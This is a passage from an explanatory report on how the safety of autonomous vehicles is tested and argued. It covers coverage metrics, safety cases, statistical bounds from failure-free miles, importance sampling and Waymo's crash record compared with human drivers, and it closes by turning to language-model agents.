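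Several experiments then cast doubt on whether higher coverage finds more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that raising neuron coverage reduced the number of defects detected and made the test images less natural. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults found by different subsets of tests. One of the more elaborate criteria had a significant positive correlation with faults in only three of 30 configurations. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the earlier programs had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, regardless of coverage.

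Later work is less one-sided. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) re-examined a study that had found coverage-driven testing worse at uncovering defects than gradient-based methods, which follow the network's gradient directly towards an error. They found that retraining a network with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered, even when they limited those tests to the smooth kinds of image change that gradient-based methods can make. Coverage-driven tests may therefore find fewer defects but different ones, which is a reason to keep them alongside other methods.

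In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, because a set of only adversarial images may expose many faults while leaving ordinary situations untested. They mainly criticize Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion that measures how widely neuron outputs vary instead of counting neurons. For one neuron, NLC equals the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set tests strictly more.

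NLC's designers dealt with this by updating the score only when it would rise, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. With the 5s first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. With the 10s first, it reaches 100 and stays there. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or know when to stop testing.

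If the tests never activated much of the network, low neuron coverage will still show it. High coverage is weak evidence that the network behaves correctly, because no neuron corresponds to a requirement and a covered neuron may still produce the wrong output on a new image.

### Counting traffic situations

Testers can instead count driving scenarios, which are easier to relate to safety. They describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a child runs out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a car speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a child 5 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as 42 km/h and 18 metres, and is the only kind that can be run as a test.

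The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly. If a logical scenario has 20 parameters and engineers try five values of each, there are

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³

combinations. At ten seconds per simulation, 10,000 computers would need about 3,000 years.

Pairwise testing covers every pair of values for any two parameters, instead of every combination of values for all of them. If each parameter has five values, any two parameters have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and each test can include only one of these, so at least 25 tests are necessary. 25 tests can cover all the pairs for at most six parameters. Twenty parameters need more, but fewer than a hundred tests are enough.

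The method assumes that each failure results from one value or a combination of two. If the car fails to detect the child only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the child wears pale clothes, a random test has a 1 in 125 chance of including that combination, and a set of 50 has about a one-in-three chance. The method also assumes that the engineers chose the right parameters and that nothing important happens between the five values of each. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that developers usually measure coverage one factor at a time or for combinations of two or three.

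Their alternative represents a traffic scene as a graph, in which each road user is a point and lines show who is following, beside or opposite whom. A program searches the graph for standard patterns, such as two cars in one lane with a third alongside. This method can handle any number of vehicles, but coverage is still measured as a share of a list of patterns that people chose.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a large American study of human drivers, which distinguishes 95 types of conflict, such as a rear-end near-collision or a turn across another car's path. People labelled a small set of driving scenes with these types. The researchers trained a large vision-language model on those labels, then used that model's labels to train a small, fast model.

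The list fixes the total at 95 conflict types, but the number covered is an estimate because a model identifies the conflicts. If a type of conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000 and the model wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000, about ten of every 11 reports are false, and a type that the fleet has rarely encountered will look well covered. The list also includes only conflicts between road users, so it leaves out failures such as a robotaxi driving into an empty closed lane.

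### Scenarios that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown to the developer, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers try to make known hazardous scenarios harmless by improving the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios through varied tests and long drives.

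Test coverage can describe only known scenarios. A developer can report that a car passed 950 of 1,000 listed scenarios, but not what share of the unknown hazardous scenarios the tests have found, because nobody knows how many exist.

Testers could try to estimate how many hazardous scenarios they have missed by using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 50 hazardous scenarios and another, working independently, finds 40, of which 20 are on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's scenarios. If its 40 scenarios are also 40% of all hazardous scenarios, there are 100 in total. The teams have found 70 between them, so 30 remain. This assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. But rare ones are harder to find, and two teams that use the same simulator tend to overlook the same things, so more than 30 probably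 remain.

A software update can also move a scenario from one class to another. Before August 2025, Waymo presumably regarded waiting for a school bus as known and harmless, but the August release made it hazardous without the company noticing. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the software version tested. For scenarios that remain unknown, ISO 21448 allows developers to base their safety argument on the rate of failures in operation, which is statistical evidence rather than a measure of coverage.

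### When a passed test does not carry over

Even a known, tested scenario covers less than it seems to. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that coverage relies on reproducible behaviour. If a car brakes safely from one starting state, testers assume it would also brake safely if started from any state along the way. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if this holds.

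The braking car in the section on safe sets is determinate. At a constant 6 m/s², it stops from 15 m/s in 18.75 metres. When it has slowed to 10 m/s, it has 8.33 metres left to travel, the same as a car that starts braking at 10 m/s, so one test covers every state on the braking curve.

Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation, four built from separate modules and four trained end to end. Seven were not determinate when braking, and none was when accelerating. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. The Carla autopilot approached a junction at 5 m/s and crossed safely ahead of an approaching car. When the researchers started it 2.7 metres further along the same path, matching its speed and the other car's position at that point in the first run, it accelerated less and crashed.

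A likely reason is that position and speed do not describe the whole state. A program may also store how hard it has been braking or which manoeuvre it has already chosen. Testers could add this information to the state, but they would then have many more states to cover.

Testers also often focus on the hardest cases, assuming that a car that passes those will pass easier ones. This assumption failed for five of the eight autopilots. For example, some collided with an arriving car that was further away than one they had avoided. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the scenario types where they occurred. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that merely rotating an arrangement of vehicles on the map could turn a pass into a failure.

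These results come from open-source and research autopilots, so they don't measure how commercial robotaxis behave. They do show that a developer must check determinacy before counting untested states as covered. Li and colleagues recommend designing for determinacy by using a single rule to compute each next state from the current one. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could design an end-to-end system so that passing a hard test guarantees passing easier ones.

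### Reporting what is thin

A developer with too few tests of some condition can at least report the gap. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Engineers list risky conditions, optionally with suggestions from a language model, and turn each into a simple rule that a program can apply to images, such as treating low brightness as a sign of night. Each condition receives a weight that rises with the severity of a missed hazard, how often the condition occurs and the risk that people trust the system too much, and falls with how easy the hazard is to detect. The program then picks the images with the highest total weight for close examination.

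Hüger tried this procedure on 1,000 street images with a small pedestrian detector. Of the 200 images the procedure chose, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34% of 200 images chosen at random. The procedure is good at gathering risky images, but the difference is mostly a consequence of how the score is defined. A miss counted only if the image belonged to at least one risky condition, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random selection could therefore score only about 37% on average, even if the detector missed a pedestrian in every image.

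Only two of the 1,000 images showed night and three showed glare. The procedure selected both night images but none of the glare images, because other images had higher total weights. No selection method could have produced strong evidence from so few images. Hüger's rule is to report the measured result and add that the evidence for these conditions is weak. He therefore makes no claim about driving safety at night or in glare, and presents the coverage figures as a guide to where failures occur, not as a measure of how robust the detector is.

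Another gap comes from the detector that the program used to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles in the images. If the detector missed everyone in an image, none of the three rules for these cases could mark it as risky, so some of the worst failures may have received a weight of zero.

### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce a thousand night scenes in an afternoon and repeat each with one parameter changed. It can also put a child in front of a car, which would be too dangerous to test on a road. But it can only cover situations that its designers have modelled. Li and colleagues note that the ten built-in maps of the widely used Carla simulator contain just two roundabouts, so random routes will rarely test one.

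Simulated tests can be too harsh or too lenient. A test is too harsh if the car could not have avoided the crash. Li and colleagues report that researchers examined 192 accidents produced by a program called AV-Fuzzer and attributed 151 to the simulated traffic rather than the autopilot. Other tests are too lenient because almost any behaviour passes. For example, a car that reaches a green light can pass whether it is driving well or ignoring the light.

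Engineers check a simulator by repeating real tests in it, and they have to check each part separately. If the simulated car stops in 18.75 metres but the real one takes 20, the brake model overstates how well the car brakes. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in real images but 0.5% in simulated images of the same scenes, the simulated images are too easy. The simulated drivers should also leave gaps and change lanes about as often as recorded ones do. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, lets manufacturers use simulation only if they show that it is valid for the scenario and that its results agree with physical tests.

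Engineers need simulation most where they have the fewest recordings to compare it with. If a simulator matches recordings from dry roads by day, that does not validate it for ice at night, and Hüger's collection would provide only two night images for that comparison.

### Arguing from tested to untested conditions

Developers cannot test every condition, so they have to argue that their results also hold for untested ones. A safety case sets out this argument in writing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy in which evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support a main claim about the whole system. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument even if the evidence for that step is true.

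Suppose a robotaxi company tests its cars on school buses:

- *Claim*: in daylight, on the streets it serves, the car stops for school buses with active signals and stays stopped.
- *Evidence*: the car did so in all 300 trials on a closed course, with buses of seven different models.
- *Argument*: the trials included everything that affects whether the car detects a bus and waits for it, so the car will behave the same way on the street.
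- *Defeater*: all the trials took place around midday, and a low sun can wash out the lights.

The company can respond with new trials in low sun, or it can narrow the claim to the hours when the sun is high. Another defeater is that no vehicle was waiting behind the car on the closed course, so the car never had to clear the way. Waymo described a similar problem in its account of its school-bus violations. Both defeaters concern the step from the closed course to the street rather than the 300 trials themselves, so running another 300 of the same kind would not resolve them.

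Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to be *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would overturn their conclusions. They recommend that reviewers argue against the case and that its steps rest on established theories. They also treat each safety measure as a possible source of new hazards. For instance, a fire-suppression system can fail. Waymo's feature for clearing the way is a similar example.

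Conventional software can meet this standard because engineers can explain why it will work in situations they did not test. For a trained network, Bloomfield and Rushby argue, engineers can only hope that it will handle new examples as well as similar ones from its training. They therefore recommend that engineers claim as little as possible about the network in the safety case and rely on simpler components that guard it. They concede that this is difficult for a car, because its guards also need trained perception to detect other road users. The safety case then depends partly on a trained component, which is where the argument from covered to uncovered conditions is weakest.

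### Criticisms and rules

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had recently received a safety case. The official inquiry, published in 2009, found that those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Searching for defeaters is partly a response to this problem, but it works only if the people searching are free to find them.

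A second problem is that there is no agreed method for calculating how confident a reader should be in the main claim. Two competent reviewers can read the same case and disagree. The developer also usually knows far more about the system than the reviewer, and decides which tests go into the case.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that has been independently assessed. Its principal author was Koopman, who criticised Waymo's school-bus recall. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer has to address each one or give a reason for excluding it, which makes awkward subjects harder to leave out. The developer must also monitor the system in use and revise the safety case when an assumption proves false. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular number of test miles or level of coverage.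 Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

UN Regulation No. 157 has legal force in the countries that apply it. Before approving a lane-keeping system under the regulation, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management procedures, and has the system tested on a track and on public roads. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems, still a draft in early 2026, would extend this approach to driverless vehicles, combining a safety case with physical tests and reporting from vehicles in use. In the United States, which does not use the UN's approval system, federal law has manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards.

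## How much failure-free operation supports how strong a claim

In the safety case for school buses, a robotaxi stopped correctly in all 300 trials. This doesn't show that the car always stops, because a car that misses one bus in 1,000 would also pass all 300 trials about three-quarters of the time. A car that misses one bus in 20 would almost never pass them all. A clean record therefore rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and a short calculation shows which rates it rules out.

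### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of λ per mile and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is e^(−λn). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. For 300 trials, the bound is 1%, or one failure in 100. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

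In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier than a human driver, its developer needs 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

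Showing an improvement takes far longer. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. The hundred test cars would take 500 years to drive that far. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the car about 96. A count of 96 can be expected to vary at random by roughly its square root, or about 10, so the difference of 24 is only about two and a half times the random variation. Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate, as do improvements in more common events such as injuries.

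Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying without pause would need more than three centuries. Two papers in 1993 applied this reasoning to software. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that testing could not establish such rates in practice. They also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. That calculation requires the versions to fail independently, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

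Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system with a clean record will keep working. If an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates, then after t failure-free hours the probability of surviving another T hours is t/(t + T). A program that has run for a year without failing thus has an even chance of surviving another year, unless the assessor knows something else in its favour. From the clean record alone, an assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more.

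### The same rule in a car standard

ISO 21448, the standard that covers hazards that arise without a broken part, allows a developer to set a driving distance in this way. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The danger is that the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind. In the example, such false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

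If all the vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, they average B = M/A kilometres between collisions. The developer may add a safety factor y, greater than 1, to make the requirement stricter. With no false braking during the test and a confidence level C, the required distance is then

τ = −ln(1 − C) · y · B.

For example, if vehicles travel 700 billion kilometres and have 140,000 collisions a year, B is 5 million kilometres. At 95% confidence, the developer needs 15 million kilometres without false braking, or 30 million with a safety factor of 2.

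The choice of benchmark matters as much as the formula. Betschinske and colleagues point out that counting every false braking as a collision is cautious, because many will not cause one. But the comparison ignores that the system cannot prevent every human rear-end collision, so it could meet the requirement and still cause more collisions than it prevents. The developer also has to repeat the calculation for each kind of hazardous behaviour.

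For driverless cars, the same derivation gives impractically long test distances. A draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much road testing as systems under constant human supervision. Under the formula, the same distance does not support a stronger claim, though it may be all a manufacturer can afford. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the distance and found that all had gaps and none could fully replace road testing.

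### What the rule assumes

The rule of three assumes independent miles, unchanged software, unchanged conditions and complete detection of failures. Robotaxi fleets violate each assumption to some extent.

Failures often cluster because every car runs the same software. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times in the spring of 2026, but on only three dates. Suppose a fleet averages 13 failures per period. The probability of a period with no failures would be about two in a million if failures were independent, but e⁻³, or 5%, if they came in an average of three independent clusters. A clean record of length n would then rule out only failure rates above 13/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three.

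A change of conditions can make most of a record irrelevant. If 0.1% of 275 million failure-free miles were in construction zones, the developer has only 275,000 miles of direct evidence about those zones. The upper bound on the failure rate there is one per 92,000 miles, and more driving elsewhere does not tighten it.

The bound is inversely proportional to the fraction of failures the developer notices, so if the developer notices only half, 3/n becomes 6/n. The cars' logs are a poor source for some failures, since a car that doesn't recognise a school bus will not record having passed it illegally. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided the evidence of illegal passes.

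### Which old miles count

Every software release changes the system, so the developer has to decide which earlier miles still count. Discarding them all is safe but leaves very little evidence. Waymo's driverless total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. That is nearly four million miles a week. If Waymo issued a release every four weeks, each would drive about 16 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on a release's death rate would be about 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Reaching 275 million miles on one release would take well over a year.

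Including miles from earlier releases in a failure rate can hide a new fault. Suppose earlier releases drove 250 million miles without a certain failure, and the latest release has had two such failures in 20 million miles. The pooled rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles, but the latest release's rate is 10 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 36.

Waymo pools data from different releases in its published comparison with human drivers. It argues that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study other safety technology. This is reasonable for estimating the fleet's effect so far. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, through tests and a safety case before deployment.

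A developer can also argue that an old result still holds after a particular change. For example, new map data for Phoenix should not affect braking in Atlanta. But such arguments can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Waymo's cars drove millions of miles before August 2025, and nothing in that record indicated that the next release would make them pass stopped school buses.

### Counting earlier evidence without overcounting it

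An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before testing begins, such as experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the test results, but the usual methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, and no one has grounds for a belief that detailed.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the complete set of probabilities that is least favourable to the system while still fitting those beliefs.

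Suppose an assessor has confidence a that the system meets an engineering target, a failure rate of at most t. The claim to support is weaker, a rate of at most b. In the worst case, the whole of a sits exactly at t, and the remaining 1 − a sits just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. After n failure-free miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

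a·e^(−tn) / [a·e^(−tn) + (1 − a)·e^(−bn)].

Suppose the claim is that an autonomous vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the target is a tenth of that rate. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the target needs about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million miles, and one who starts at 10% needs about 524 million. Most of the reduction in mileage comes from the starting confidence, which the method cannot supply. Starting at 90% would need a great deal of support for a trained network, which engineers cannot analyse line by line.

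A belief that the failure rate is "at most t" allows the rate to be exactly zero, which a single failure would disprove. In the worst case, that failure would reduce the assessor's confidence in the bound to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also has to specify a smallest plausible rate.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes several extensions of the method. One uses evidence gathered before a software change to assess the system afterwards, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the change made the system no less safe. In another, the operator starts with a small fleet, uses the method to make a cautious forecast for a limited future distance, and expands deployment as the forecast improves.

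Salako and Muhammad study logs that record a failure without recording its type. They consider a monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Their example is a synthetic log of 50,000 decisions with two failures of each type.

Knowing the type of each failure can reverse an assessor's conclusion. Suppose the monitor is either good or bad, and the assessor considers both equally likely. Over 50,000 decisions, both versions average five false positives, but the good one averages 0.05 false negatives and the bad one five. If a coarse log records only that there were four failures, the assessor's confidence that the monitor is good rises to about 90%, because a good monitor would average about five failures and a bad one ten. A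 detailed log of the same failures shows that two were false negatives. A good monitor would almost never produce two, so the assessor's confidence falls to about 1%.

The study extends conservative Bayesian inference to such gaps in the data. It finds that coarse logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. Better logs are therefore worth collecting, but they leave some uncertainty, because once the monitor has made a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad note that analysts must reconstruct the missing outcome by simulation, which may be wrong.

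### A thousand rare hazards

Developers fix the failures they count, so the system should improve as it drives. How quickly it improves depends on how rare the remaining hazards are.

Suppose a system has 1,000 separate hazards, each of which occurs on average once per 100 million miles. At the start it meets one hazard about every 100,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers fix each hazard perfectly the first time it appears. The chance that a given hazard has not appeared after n miles is e^(−n/100,000,000), so the expected number still unseen is

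1,000 · e^(−n/100,000,000).

After 100 million miles, about 368 hazards remain. After 300 million miles, about 50 remain, and the fleet meets one roughly every two million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would still meet two a week on average. If each encounter with a hazard killed someone, the developer would need about 680 million miles to bring the fatality rate down to that of human drivers.

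These are favourable assumptions. If there were instead 10,000 hazards that each occurred once per billion miles, the system would start with the same overall rate of one per 100,000 miles, and early test results would look the same. But after 300 million miles about 7,400 hazards would remain, and the fleet would still meet one every 135,000 miles, because each repair removes only a ten-thousandth of the original failure rate. The developer can recognise this situation from the incident reports, where almost every failure is of a new kind.

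### Making rare events common

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but in ordinary simulation nearly all of them are uneventful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call this the "curse of rarity". They make dangerous behaviour by other vehicles more frequent in the simulation, then correct the result for the increased frequency, a technique called importance sampling.

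Suppose that an overtaking vehicle cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and that the car under test crashes in 1% of these cases. The car then crashes once per million encounters, so ordinary simulation needs about 100 million encounters to record 100 crashes. If the tester raises the frequency of dangerous cut-ins to one in ten, the car crashes once per 1,000 encounters, and about 100,000 encounters are enough. Dangerous cut-ins are now 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, so the tester counts each crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated rate is still one per million, but the simulation needs only a thousandth as many encounters.

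In real traffic, danger builds up over many small decisions by several vehicles, so the tester must also decide when each should misbehave. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Shuo Feng and colleagues, trains the surrounding vehicles to make that decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow here because almost no moment of driving has any bearing on a crash. The dense version removes the irrelevant moments from the training data. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. At those rates, 11 billion miles of testing would be reduced to between 110,000 and 11 million miles.

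In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu's group tried its method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. Autoware showed six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that the testers had not known about. But ordinary simulation could also have measured a crash rate this high, because 33,000 simulated miles would produce about 100 crashes. It would be harder to apply the method to a car that crashes less often than a person.

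In that application, the result depends heavily on the traffic model. If three in 10,000 overtaking vehicles cut in dangerously on real roads, but only one in 10,000 does in the model, the estimated crash rate is too low by a factor of three. Running more tests narrows the statistical interval around the wrong number. Developers build traffic models from recordings of ordinary driving, which contain few of the dangerous moments that importance sampling simulates more often. Importance sampling therefore requires developers to know how often people do dangerous things, instead of observing enough crashes. This is easier because near-misses and bad cut-ins are far more common than crashes.

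### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's crash data cover 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The method follows a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and the researchers have submitted it to a journal.

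| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Nonfatal injury | 14 | 75 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any crash a person would report to the police | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60–75% |

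The counts in Waymo's rows follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals in those rows are calculated as if the human figure were exact, and they reflect only random variation in Waymo's count, not errors in the comparison itself.

The most severe category has the widest interval relative to the crash rate that remains, because it rests on about three crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That claim is too broad without the type of crash, since the table gives a factor of about 19 for serious injuries, with an interval from roughly 7 to 90, and a factor between five and seven for all injuries.

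Neither comparison establishes a rate for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, and at that rate the chance of having none is one in three. Waymo says it has not driven enough to report a statistically significant result for fatal crashes. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if no deaths occur and the software stays the same.

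### Objections to the comparison

The Bloomberg article *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers that we don't know. A central complaint, according to Gizmodo's summary, is that much of the underlying data comes from Waymo. The IIHS study only partly addresses this. Its researchers judged the crashes themselves, using federally required reports, and took the human figures from state police records. But they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report. Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

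The researchers judged subjectively which crashes a person would have reported, and counted only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. Police involvement was much more common in the crashes they counted, which suggests that they sorted them sensibly. Waymo's injury comparison instead raises the human injury rate, to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the correction does not account for most of the difference.

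Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good argument against empty cars explaining most of the result.

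Adjusting for where the cars drive is harder. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mainly on slow streets, a benchmark that includes fast suburban roads makes it look better. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives, but not for the time of day. This may make Waymo look worse, because human drivers crash more often late at night.

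The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right benchmark for estimating the effect of replacing average drivers, but not for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as an attentive person. Vehicle age seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

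Small samples cause errors in both directions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, based on two crashes. The data are consistent with anything from a rate far below the human one to one more than three times as high. Impact NYC, a New York campaign group, claimed that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire cars, in a passage that Miller (2026) quotes and disputes. Waymo has had three serious crashes, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. If the claim were true under the same definition, New York's for-hire cars would seriously injure or kill someone less often per mile than American drivers kill someone. That is hard to believe, and a difference in definitions is a more plausible explanation.

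The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* calls Zipper's position "completely wrong" and puts the reduction in serious crashes at 80% to 90%. The evidence supports this view for injuries on the city streets where Waymo has driven. Two groups with different methods found similar reductions, and none of the known biases looks large enough to cancel them. Doubt is still reasonable about freeways, which both comparisons exclude, and about deaths, other companies and new places.

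### A good average and a persistent fault

A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still repeat a dangerous mistake. Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk a system poses to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario. Waymo's injury rate measures macroscopic risk, while an investigation into how its vehicles behave around school buses or construction zones concerns microscopic risk.

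The average is very insensitive to such faults. Chance alone makes a count of 183 injury crashes vary by about 14 in either direction. A fault that injured ten people over 271 million miles would be indistinguishable from this variation, and the reduction would still be around 82%. A fault that has not yet injured anyone is not in the count. If each illegal pass of a school bus has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child, a thousand passes will most likely not change the injury rate.

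Crash rates have fallen much more for some types of crash than for others. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, even though their rate has fallen too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total only if its rate falls by more than the overall rate. The robotaxis probably didn't cause most of the front-to-rear crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes and were hit from behind in 13.

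Not every crash is evidence of a fault in the driving software. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off.

To measure how often a specific fault occurs, an assessor has to count the situations in which it could occur, such as encounters with loading school buses. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that its cars pass fewer than one loading bus in 1,000 if they made 3,000 correct stops in a row. All the stops would have to be made on the current software, and someone would have to check each one independently of the car.

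## Estimating how language-model agents will behave once deployed

An assessor can count a robotaxi's encounters with school buses because anyone watching the video can recognise a bus, and because the car can do little except steer, brake and accelerate. A software agent built on a language model may receive any text, from a medical question to the contents of a company's servers, and can respond with any text or any command its tools accept. The stopping distance marked the edge of the braking car's safe set, but no formula separates the commands a user would approve from the rest.

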